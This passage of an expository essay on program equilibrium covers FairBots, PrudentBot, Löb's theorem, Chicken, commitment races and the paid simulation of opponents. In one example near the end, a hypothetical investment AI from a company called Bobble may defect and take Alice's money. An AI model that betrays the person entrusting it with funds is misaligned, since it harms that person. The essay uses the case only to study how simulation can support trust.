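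The computer running the tournament can also affect the results. When Mennen first tried to enforce the ten-second limit, a test program with an endless loop ran for about 18 seconds because the thread that was supposed to stop it did not wake up on time. Mennen decided to check the clock by hand and throw out late answers. In 2014, the organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times, and two programs that normally cooperated with each other stopped doing so in two of the runs. In one run TwoFacedTit defected in round 50 for no apparent reason, and in the other its opponent did so in round 43. Each defection led to mutual defection for the rest of the match. A participant who examined the logs could suggest only irregular processing times as the cause.

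### Counting steps instead of seconds

A limit on the number of computing steps gives the same result on every machine. In 2013, a participant proposed such a limit for the ε-grounded FairBot. The bot would stop a simulation and defect after a number of steps equal to a billion times the cube of the programs' length.

If the FairBot does the counting itself, each simulated step takes several real ones, and the slowdown multiplies from level to level. The proposal acknowledged this but relied on the chains being short on average. How short they need to be depends on how much the counting slows each level. Suppose each level makes the next ten times slower and the outermost simulation has a billion steps. The ninth level then has room for a single step. With ε at 0.01, about 91 per cent of chains make nine or more calls, so most games would end in defection. With ε at 1/3, fewer than 3 per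 cent of chains are that long.

The game's own interpreter could count the steps without this overhead. A comment under the August 2026 post proposes such a system, in which each program starts with a fixed allowance of steps, called gas. To simulate another program, it must give that program some of its remaining gas, which the simulated program can use for its own simulations in turn. A stalling opponent can therefore waste only the steps it receives, and all the simulations together cannot use more than the original allowance, even if each program runs several others.

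Gas guarantees that the programs finish, but not that they cooperate. A program with too little gas left to run another simulation has to make a default move. Among FairBots, that move passes up the chain of simulations to the real game, so they defect if their default is defection and cooperate if it is cooperation. Cooperation passes up from the bottom of a chain of MimicBots in the same way.

A program can also use its step allowance to tell the real game from a simulation. If everyone knows that programs start with a million steps, a program that starts with a million cannot be in a simulation, because its simulator would already have used some. It can defect when it starts with a million steps and cooperate when it starts with fewer, so a FairBot that simulates it will find only cooperation. MimicBots with a known highest rank have the same weakness, and the remedy is also the same: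 the game could draw the starting allowance at random, with no upper limit, so that any allowance a program receives could also occur in a simulation. If each FairBot passes on a fixed number of steps fewer than it received, the calculation for randomly ranked MimicBots applies, so each allowance has to be at least two-thirds as likely as the one a level below it.

### Charging for time

Under a ten-second deadline, an answer after 9.9 seconds counts in full and one after 10.1 seconds is worthless. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) replaces the deadline with a gradual reduction in payoff. If a program takes t steps, its player's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the computers of the time. A computation of ten billion steps would then reduce the payoff by about 1 per cent, from 3 points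 to 2.97.

Under Fortnow's rule, a program that never halts earns 0, and its opponent gets the highest payoff that the opponent's move could have earned, which is 5 for a defector. Mennen's rule would give that defector 1. Fortnow's rule keeps players from losing points through someone else's endless loop, but it also rewards them for causing one. For example, a program could loop forever against CooperateBot and defect against JusticeBot. JusticeBot would get stuck in its test and earn 0, while the program would earn 5.

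Fortnow's equilibrium programs avoid this trap. They first compare texts, as CliqueBot does, and play the agreed moves if the texts match. If the texts differ, they simulate the opponent in the actual game, with no substitute, and choose the move that is worst for it. The model does not let programs draw random numbers while they run, so the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in reality. An opponent that stalls the simulation forever therefore never finishes its own run either, and gets zero.

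Because the punishing program simulates its opponent before choosing its own move, it can punish more severely than a program that has to guess. In a game where the deviator wins a point by matching the punisher's choice of heads or tails, a punisher that chooses at random holds the deviator to half a point on average, while one that simulates the deviator holds it to zero. Fortnow proves a folk theorem based on this punishment. The players can also make coordinated random moves by combining random strings from their two programs, much as Cooper and colleagues' players can combine their lists.

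The theorem requires that both players be able to earn more than their punishment payoff, because even a tiny penalty for computation time can upset an agreement from which one player gains nothing. In Fortnow's example, the first player has a move that earns 1 whatever the second player does. An agreement that also gives the first player an average of 1 would be stable if there were no time penalty. With the penalty, the first player does better by making the safe move immediately, without comparing the program texts.

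By the same reasoning, two ε-grounded FairBots are not an exact equilibrium under Fortnow's charge for time. A FairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot, so a player facing a FairBot earns 3 with either FairBot or CooperateBot, but CooperateBot answers at once and loses almost nothing to the charge. The player therefore does slightly better by switching to CooperateBot, and the other player can then switch to DefectBot and earn 5. The gain from the first switch might be less than a thousandth of a point, which a real player could well ignore. Fortnow's own programs do not have this problem in the prisoner's dilemma. If a player replaces one with CooperateBot to save time, the two programs' texts no longer match, so the other program simulates CooperateBot and defects against it.

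## Proving instead of simulating, and how to treat an unconditional cooperator

The Löbian FairBot never runs its opponent. It looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express facts about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers. Vladimir Slepnev devised this FairBot in unpublished work, and Barasz and colleagues published it with the theory behind it. If everything PA proves about programs is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, since FairBot cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. For the same reason, it always defects against DefectBot, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with it.

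### Why two copies cooperate

When two Löbian FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule, as they did for the naive copying rule. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the matter. It concerns any statement P:

If PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because PA cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. If P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, meeting the condition would mean that PA proves its own consistency, and by the theorem PA would then also prove the contradiction. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

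Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". PA can prove from the programs' code that if P is provable, then P is true, because each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The proof of the theorem for this case is short enough to check, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines it in words. The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself, much as a quine does: "If PA proves this sentence, both FairBots cooperate."

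1. Suppose PA proves S. PA can then also prove that it proves S, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Combining this with what S says, PA proves that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if PA proves S, both FairBots cooperate. This is exactly what S says, and PA can carry out the same reasoning, so PA proves S.
4. By steps 1 and 2 again, both FairBots cooperate.

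The FairBots can be written in different programming languages, because the argument doesn't depend on comparing their texts. They can even use different proof systems, as long as both systems contain a common core in which the argument works. Barasz and colleagues give an example in which the two systems contradict each other.

### A more elementary route

James Payor proposed a different cooperation condition, which a 2026 forum post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, lists as equivalent to FairBot's. It can be stated in terms of betrayal, where an opponent betrays a program if the opponent defects even though PA proves that the program cooperates. A program that is fair in this sense cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent does not betray it.

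Suppose two fair programs, A and B, play each other:

1. If PA proves that A cooperates, it also proves that A does not betray B, since betrayal involves defecting. B therefore cooperates.
2. So B never defects when PA proves that A cooperates, which means that B never betrays A. PA can follow this reasoning from B's code.
3. PA has now proved what A needs to know, so A cooperates. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that B cooperates.

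This proof needs neither Löb's theorem nor a sentence that refers to itself. Löb's theorem is used only to show that the new condition always leads to the same move as the old one.

### Proofs of limited length

No program can determine in general whether a statement has a proof, so FairBot as defined so far is not a real program. A real version has to stop searching at some point. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considers a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters. If k is very small, this FairBot defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than k characters.

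Two copies cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for proofs of limited length. The result is surprising because each copy seems to need a proof about the other's proof about its own proof, and so on, which would never fit within the limit. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them, like Critch, at first wrongly answered that the copies would defect. Programs with different code and different limits also cooperate with each other, as long as each one cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will, and its limit allows for the length of the opponent's code.

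*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes how large k must be as an open problem. It suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

The search may also take far too long. If a program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the programmer can choose the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works best when the programmers know roughly what the opposing program will look like, since a stored proof may not apply to a program written differently. Duclaux and colleagues verified the cooperation result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They proved what the two programs would do instead of running the searches,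 which would be impractical.

### A program that gives the benefit of the doubt

Critch and colleagues also study a program that seems more cooperative than FairBot. CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It never defects against a cooperator, so it never exploits its opponent. Yet when two CUPODs with large search limits play each other, both defect.

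Two CUPODs defect against each other even though each gives the other the benefit of the doubt. The argument is the one for FairBot with the two moves exchanged. If PA proves that both CUPODs defect, each finds the proof and defects, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. In both cases, searching for proof of an outcome brings that outcome about. A programmer who wants mutual cooperation therefore has to make the program look for proof of cooperation, as FairBot does.

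Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would exploit CUPOD if the two met. The programs are mirror images, but this does not guarantee opposite moves if the proof system treats the words "cooperate" and "defect" differently. Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture for a system in which the two words are interchangeable, so every proof has a mirror image of the same length and the programs must make opposite moves. Since nobody can exploit FairBot, FairBot must be the one that defects, earning 5 while CUPOD earns 0.

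### A prover meets a simulator

The Löbian FairBot (the prover) and the ε-grounded FairBot (the simulator) test their opponents in different ways, but they cooperate with each other. Oesterheld proves this as follows.

1. If PA proves that the simulator cooperates, the prover cooperates, by its definition.
2. If the prover cooperates, the simulator cooperates too, either outright or by copying the prover's move.
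3. Together, these show that if PA proves that the simulator cooperates, then it does cooperate. PA can establish this from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the simulator cooperates. The prover finds this proof and cooperates, and the simulator copies it.

A proof in PA has to account for a program that makes random choices. Oesterheld handles this by treating the random numbers as an extra input. The proof then needs to cover only two cases, one in which the numbers make the simulator cooperate outright and one in which they make it run the prover.

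Neither player can gain by switching programs, because no program earns more than 3 against the prover, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no program earns more than 3 on average against the simulator if ε is at most 1/3. The match also doesn't need a long chain of simulations, because the prover does not run the simulator. But the simulator has to wait for the prover's search, so a short time limit could still prevent cooperation.

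### What each method needs from its opponent

Unlike a simulator, a prover needs code it can analyse. If its opponent's code is too tangled to verify, the prover defects, even when the opponent would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, because it gives programmers a reason to write programs whose cooperation is easy to check.

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld wondered what programs anyone could prove things about in practice. Filan replied that the proofs might stand for less exact but well-founded beliefs, though neither knew whether something like Löb's theorem would hold for such beliefs.

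Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with a probability of at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. With large enough search limits, two copies both cooperate with a probability of at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. If q is 0.95, this is at least 90 per cent. The program doesn't have to prove which move its opponent will make, but it still has to prove how likely the opponent is to cooperate.

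### How PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot

Both FairBots cooperate with CooperateBot and earn 3, although defecting would earn 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and make its host much sicker, but doesn't. Nobody would infect their friends to reward the virus for not mutating. They think people are tempted to reward CooperateBot because they imagine it as a person who has chosen to trust.

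A modal agent cannot solve the problem by considering only how its opponent treats it. If such an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then PA proves that FairBot cooperates in return, just as it proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The agent cannot distinguish the two, so it cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

PrudentBot gets the missing information by asking how the opponent treats DefectBot:

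```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot,
    and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot,
        cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5 points. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the two tests, so PrudentBot's matches with them end in mutual cooperation. No opponent can exploit PrudentBot, because the first test requires a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it.

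### Why PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system

The second test would fail against FairBot if PrudentBot used only PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so a proof that FairBot defects has to rely on PA being consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 includes it as an axiom.

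FairBot can reason about PrudentBot without assuming the extra axiom, that PA is consistent. It only has to verify that PA+1 contains the proof that PrudentBot's second test requires, and PA can do this by checking the proof line by line. PrudentBot's move then depends only on whether PA proves that FairBot cooperates, and FairBot's move depends on whether PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates. This is the same loop as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem resolves it in the same way.

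PA+1 is too weak for PrudentBot to recognise every cooperator. A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. No opponent can exploit this program, and it cooperates with its own copy. But PA+1 can't prove that the program defects against DefectBot without proving its own consistency, so PrudentBot defects against the program. PrudentBot can recognise more cooperators if its second test uses a stronger system, such as PA+1 with an axiom stating that PA+1 is consistent. Repeating this step still leaves some cooperators unrecognised. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with some member of a family of increasingly slow FairBots.

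The ε-grounded FairBot causes a simpler problem, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. A PrudentBot that requires certain defection therefore defects against it. Oesterheld relaxes the second test, so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01, for example, PrudentBot averages 3 points from the match when θ is at most 0.99, but only 1.04 when θ is higher.

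### PrudentBot with a limited search

Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem whether there is a version of PrudentBot with limited searches. Duclaux and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the length of the proof needed to show that a search has failed. Their example is a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. It cannot find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. It therefore defects, but any proof of this is longer than k characters.

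The same difficulty affects EBot, a program from the 2013 tournament that Duclaux and colleagues include in their analysis. EBot checks by simulation that its opponent defects against DefectBot. A FairBot with a limited search passes EBot's tests, so EBot cooperates with it. To cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove that EBot will cooperate, which requires proving that FairBot's own search fails against DefectBot. Nobody knows whether that proof fits within FairBot's limit. If it does, both cooperate; otherwise, FairBot defects and EBot earns 0. Raising the limit may not help, because it also lengthens the search whose failure FairBot has to prove.

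### Asking whether the opponent would tolerate defection

PrudentBot uses an opponent's treatment of DefectBot to infer how the opponent would respond if PrudentBot defected. Filan and Oesterheld found this unsatisfying, since an opponent may treat DefectBot and PrudentBot differently. They would have preferred a program that could check whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, and that would defect if so.

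Suppose a prover first looks for a PA proof of the statement "if this program defects, the opponent cooperates", and defects if it finds one. Otherwise it follows FairBot's rule. This program exploits CooperateBot, because the statement is provable for that opponent. In the interview, Oesterheld at first thought the idea might work, but then remembered that a copy of the program may be unable to prove that the first search fails.

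The trouble is clear when the program plays an exact copy of itself. The two always make the same move, so "if this program defects, its copy cooperates" is true only if both cooperate. If PA proved this statement, the program would defect, making the statement false, so no such proof exists. FairBot's rule lets the program cooperate only if PA proves that the copy cooperates. That claim is equivalent to the quoted statement, so PA can't prove it either, and the program defects against its copy.

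Using PA+1 for the second search solves this, because PA+1 can prove that the first search fails, and the Löbian argument then works. But the new program and an ordinary FairBot defect against each other. FairBot searches for proofs in PA, which cannot prove that any search fails, so FairBot cannot prove that the new program will cooperate. PrudentBot avoids this because its cooperation depends only on searches that succeed.

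A simulator has even fewer options. It can run its opponent against DefectBot, or against a copy of itself edited to defect, but each is a different program from the simulator, and the opponent may respond to the difference. If it runs the opponent against its own unedited code, it learns only how the opponent responds to that code. It also can't defect once to see what happens, as a player in a repeated game could, because it has only one move. Filan considered running the opponent and editing the memory where the opponent stores the simulator's move, but was not convinced that even this would answer the right question.

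Oesterheld pointed out that the question becomes clearer if the rules let programs interact only by running each other. A program could then replace the result of every run of itself inside the opponent's code with a move of its choice. NiceProbeInspector, the program from *A failed solution to open-source game theory* that edits its opponent's source code, makes this kind of replacement but inserts only "cooperate". It therefore checks whether the opponent would cooperate with a cooperator, but not whether it would also cooperate with a defector. CooperateBot passes this check, so NiceProbeInspector gives up the same 2 points as the FairBots. A second check that inserted "defect" would identify CooperateBot, because it would still cooperate.

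A second check would not help NiceProbeInspector cooperate with its own copy, because the copy never runs its opponent and the edit therefore has nothing to replace. A comment under the post suggests that the betrayal-based definition of fairness is the proof-based version of what NiceProbeInspector looks for. Two programs that are fair by this definition cooperate, because each can reason about the other's search for a proof, which is the kind of reasoning NiceProbeInspector was meant to avoid.

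### Whether an apparent CooperateBot is safe to exploit

How best to treat CooperateBot depends on who might have submitted it. In a real tournament, many entrants have thought about the game for only a few minutes. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30 per cent of programs would do nothing useful, and he thought that entrants should mostly try to exploit them. People did submit CooperateBots in 2013. Filan added that most things in the world are not strategic. A program that treats every object, even a water bottle, as a possible strategic opponent will make many bad decisions.

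But a program that meets CooperateBot may be inside a JusticeBot's simulation, and if it defects there, JusticeBot will defect in the real game. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and earns 5 points, while the Löbian FairBot cooperates and earns 3. Against JusticeBot and every higher MimicBot, PrudentBot ends in mutual defection and earns 1, while FairBot again earns 3. If the two programs do equally well against everyone else, PrudentBot scores higher only when CooperateBots outnumber JusticeBots and higher MimicBots combined.

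Oesterheld imagined a tournament in which each program receives the name of its opponent's author. A program would then have reason to be cautious with a CooperateBot from someone who has published on program equilibrium, but a newcomer's CooperateBot would probably be a mistake. Without that information, a program could try to determine from its opponent's code whether the opponent was designed strategically, and defect if it wasn't. Filan worried that programmers would write this check differently and that some would get it wrong. The check would also make a program more complicated and so harder for proof-based opponents to verify.

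Critch and colleagues also suggest that PrudentBots, by exploiting CooperateBots, could drive them out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. FairBots do not have this effect. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common, using eight programs, including FairBot but not PrudentBot. Every population ended in full cooperation, and in most of them FairBot, CooperateBot and JusticeBot survived together. These three cooperate with one another and earn the same score, so nothing reduces the number of CooperateBots.

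This can let DefectBot spread. If a fraction x of such a population are CooperateBots, a new DefectBot earns 5 points from each of them and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1 + 4x. The residents average 3, so DefectBot does better than they do when x is more than one half.

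## When being able to simulate is a disadvantage

PrudentBot can exploit CooperateBot because CooperateBot ignores its opponent. In other games, such as Chicken, a program that ignores its opponent has the advantage over one that simulates it. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to swerve or drive straight. The payoffs below are those of the prisoner's dilemma with the 0 and the 1 exchanged.

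| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Row drives straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The best reply to a driver who swerves is to drive straight, and the best reply to one who drives straight is to swerve. Suppose one player submits a program that simulates its opponent and always plays the best reply:

```
BestReplyBot(opponent):
    run the opponent against BestReplyBot
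    play the move that earns more against the observed move
```

The other player submits StraightBot, which always drives straight. BestReplyBot simulates it and swerves, so BestReplyBot earns 1 and StraightBot earns 5. BestReplyBot would drive straight against a program that always swerves, and the payoffs would be reversed. A programmer who expects to face BestReplyBot therefore does best by submitting StraightBot. BestReplyBot's programmer has no better option either, since no program earns more than 1 against StraightBot. The two programs form a program equilibrium in which the simulator earns less than its opponent.

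BestReplyBot in effect lets its opponent move first. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower observes it and picks the best reply. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave the example of an auctioneer who publishes the algorithm that will choose the winner, and bidders who then respond to it.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a similar game in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and credit it to Slepnev. A human and a computer agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly, and the human has heard that it is a powerful predictor. The human writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing.

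Predicting an opponent can be a disadvantage even when the predictions are imperfect. A forum post, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reduces the game to numbers from 0 to 3, so that the real choice is between 1 and 2. Writing 1 earns the human a dollar for certain. Writing 2 earns 2 dollars if the agent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if the agent wrongly expects a 1 and writes 2. So the human should write 2 if the agent is right more than half the time. One reader commented that a player gets the same advantage by showing their move and leaving the room. Another pointed out that a rock on the accelerator can beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. A human driver who wants the rock's advantage has to convince the other driver that they won't swerve at the last moment, whereas a submitted program's code is fixed.

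### Copying instead of playing the best reply

Howard saw that BestReplyBot is no use in the prisoner's dilemma because it always defects. Oesterheld told Filan that the naive copying rule does better if its author submits it first and the other programmer knows this. The second programmer can then get 3 with a program that cooperates or 1 with one that defects, so they choose the one that cooperates.

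Copying also works in Chicken. Against a copier, an opponent that swerves earns 3, while one that drives straight crashes and earns 0. The simulator's disadvantage therefore comes from playing the best reply, not from simulating. But to benefit from copying, a player has to accept a crash with any StraightBot whose author did not foresee being copied, earning 0 when it could have swerved and earned 1.

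The simulator does not have to retaliate every time. If it drives straight with probability r after observing that its opponent does, the opponent averages 5(1 − r) points. This is no more than the 3 points the opponent would get by swerving if r is at least 2/5. At r = 2/5, the simulator averages 0.6 points against StraightBot, only 0.4 less than if it always swerved.

### When both players want to be the one simulated

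If both players reason that their opponent will simulate them and give way, both submit StraightBot and crash. If both submit BestReplyBot, neither program finishes. They do finish if BestReplyBot swerves without simulating with a small probability ε, like the FairBot that sometimes cooperates without simulating. The last program in a chain of simulations then swerves, the program simulating it drives straight, the next one swerves, and so on. Each player's move depends on whether its chain has an odd or even number of calls, and the two are about equally likely. Each of the four outcomes therefore occurs about a quarter of the time, and both players' payoffs average about 2.25.

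| | BestReplyBot | StraightBot |
|---|---|---|
| **BestReplyBot** | 2.25, 2.25 | 1, 5 |
| **StraightBot** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Choosing between these programs is itself a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each submits StraightBot 11 times out of 15 and averages 1.33 points. In the corresponding equilibrium of Chicken without programs, each player averages 1.67.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general difficulty. Agents that always respond to the incentives in front of them will give way to any commitment they learn about, so each wants to commit before learning about the other's. Two drivers in Chicken may throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. The advantage doesn't depend on clock time. A StraightBot written a year after a BestReplyBot still has it, because the StraightBot never looks at its opponent. Both agents would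 benefit from learning more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

Punishing such commitments can deter them, but only if the players agree on what deserves punishment. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that resolve to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives you, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their standards conflict and they end up at war.

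The same thing can happen in the number game. Suppose one program is written to accept no less than 5 dollars and the other to treat 6 as its fair share. The numbers add up to 11, and both get nothing. Milder punishment reduces the loss. If the first program writes 4 instead of 5 with a probability of 5/6, the second averages 5 dollars, so it gains nothing by demanding 6, and the first averages 3.33 dollars.

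If commitments became binding only after a waiting period, both sides could withdraw, but they could then race to be the one that refuses to withdraw. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic about what an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could work out, but accepts that if both sides commit before looking, each may find that it has made a severe threat against a side that has done the same.

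### A powerful agent and a weaker predictor

In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which extra computing power costs an agent almost a million dollars. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or that box and another containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In Drescher's version, the agent can simulate the predictor in full. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it understands how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has.

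1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the closed box is full.
2. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both.
3. The predictor does not need a simulation to foresee this. It knows that the agent will treat the prediction as a settled fact, so it leaves the closed box empty.
4. The agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that predictably took only the closed box would get $1,000,000.

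The agent's simulation is accurate throughout, but the agent loses because, like BestReplyBot, it plays the best reply to a move that depended on how it would reply. The prisoner's dilemma version works the same way. A predictor cooperates only if it expects cooperation, and a more powerful opponent works out the predictor's move and defects. The predictor foresees this and defects too, so both earn 1 instead of 3.

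In 2011, Slepnev turned the problem into one about proofs. Two later cases show what the result depends on. They use PA, the axioms for whole numbers that the Löbian FairBot uses, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that whatever PA proves about programs is true.

Suppose the predictor uses PA and the agent uses ZFC. The agent can then prove that the predictor's conclusions are correct, and therefore that the closed box is full if and only if the agent takes only that box. So the agent takes only that box and gets $1,000,000.

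If the agent and the predictor swap axioms, and the agent searches for much longer than the predictor, the agent can follow the predictor's search line by line and discover what is in the box, but it cannot prove that the predictor's conclusions are true. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000, and if it is empty, $1,000. It takes both either way. The predictor's axioms guarantee that the agent's proofs are sound, so the predictor can prove in advance that the agent will take both.

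*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, a forum post based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, finds the same contrast when both sides have halting oracles, hypothetical devices that determine whether a program ever finishes. The problem can therefore arise without a shortage of computing time. It depends on whether the agent can trust the predictor's reasoning.

An agent with no proof of the predictor's reliability is arguably right to take both boxes, but it also concludes that taking only the closed box would earn it nothing. This conclusion is vacuously true because the agent never takes only the closed box. It is also misleading, because a predictable policy of doing so would have filled the box.

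Another objection is that the problem is unfair. Filan gave the extreme example of someone who detects which decision theory a person uses and punches them for it. Oesterheld replied that most people would want a fair test to depend on what the person does. Drescher's predictor responds only to the choice it expects, but whether it can foresee that choice depends on how the agent reaches it. The predictor can foresee that an agent will take one box on principle, but it may be unable to follow a long simulation that ends in the same choice.

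### Deciding before looking

One remedy is for the agent to choose a policy before it makes any observations. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with blackmail. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and an agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher can predict what the agent will do and releases the virus only if the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, but the researcher never releases it against an agent whose policy is to refuse.

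In Drescher's problem, the best policy is to take only the closed box, whatever the simulation shows. The predictor can foresee this, so it fills the box. But the agent has to choose the policy before it runs the simulation, and it needs some computation to understand the problem. Nobody has a general rule for which calculations an agent should finish before choosing. If it chooses too early, it may commit itself to a bad policy, as in a commitment race.

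The agent also has to treat the results of its own calculations as observations, which ordinary policy selection does not require. Soares and Fallenstein's agent in the number game already chooses among policies by searching for proofs about their consequences, but it still writes 1. An agent might realise that acting on a very long proof would cost it money, but it would then need a way to ignore a proof it had already found. Even a firm policy of never writing less than 5 would help only against humans who foresaw it, because if a human wrote 9 anyway, both would get nothing.

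*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a different approach, in which the agent compares several models of how its choices affect its payoff and favours the optimistic ones. This agent handles Drescher's problem correctly but fails on other problems. For example, it may keep pressing a button that gives it an electric shock each time, because some model always predicts that the next press will start an endless supply of rewards.

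### Paying to simulate an opponent

In the games so far, simulating the other player does not reduce a player's payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which it does, and one player can choose whether to simulate. The simulator learns the other player's exact move, even if that player randomises, and then plays the best reply. The other player does not know whether it has been simulated.

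In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble invest it. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses all her money and Bobble gets $150,000. If Alice can't simulate the system, she expects it to defect, so she walks out. Simulating the system costs her $7,000. The table lists the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

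| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice cannot simply simulate every time. Bobble would then always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly, which would tempt Bobble to defect. In equilibrium, both randomise:

- Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Simulation then saves Alice an average of 0.07 × $100,000, exactly what it costs.
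- Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly. Defection then earns Bobble an average of $150,000/6 = $25,000, the same as cooperation.

Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. Without simulation, both would have earned nothing. If the cost falls to $1,000, Bobble defects only 1 per cent of the time, but Alice simulates as often as before because Bobble's incentive to defect has not changed. This equilibrium holds until the cost reaches $20,000, when Alice's average gain falls to zero. There is also still an equilibrium in which Alice walks out without simulating. Simulation is not worth paying for if she expects Bobble to defect at least 72 per cent of the time.

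Alice benefits from playing the best reply because the best reply to cooperation is to trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simulator of this kind would learn nothing worth the effort. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that simulation that takes little effort can help both players whenever trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, meaning that both would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to a move first. (The theorem also excludes certain ties between payoffs.) In practice, Alice also has to make sure that Bobble does not show her one program and run another.

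### Games in which simulation hurts someone

Simulation can also help one player at the other's expense, or harm both. The table below gives payoffs for three more of the paper's games, with the simulator's payoff first. The last column ignores the small cost of simulation.

| Game | Without simulation | With cheap simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing one of ten numbers | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 |
| Commitment game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
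| Joint project | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |

In the guessing game, the simulator wins 1 point by naming the other player's number and loses 1 point otherwise. Simulation reveals the number, so only the simulator gains. In every game where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can gain from simulation, although it may gain nothing.

The commitment game has these payoffs:

| | Other player goes left | Other player goes right |
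|---|---|---|
| **Simulator goes up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator goes down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always does better by going left, so the simulator goes down and earns 2. If the other player expects to be simulated, they go right, because the simulator will respond by going up. The other player then earns 2 instead of 1, and the simulator earns only 1. The simulator can end up with this lower payoff even if simulation is free and voluntary, although the original equilibrium remains possible in that case. If someone pays the simulator to simulate, the original equilibrium disappears.

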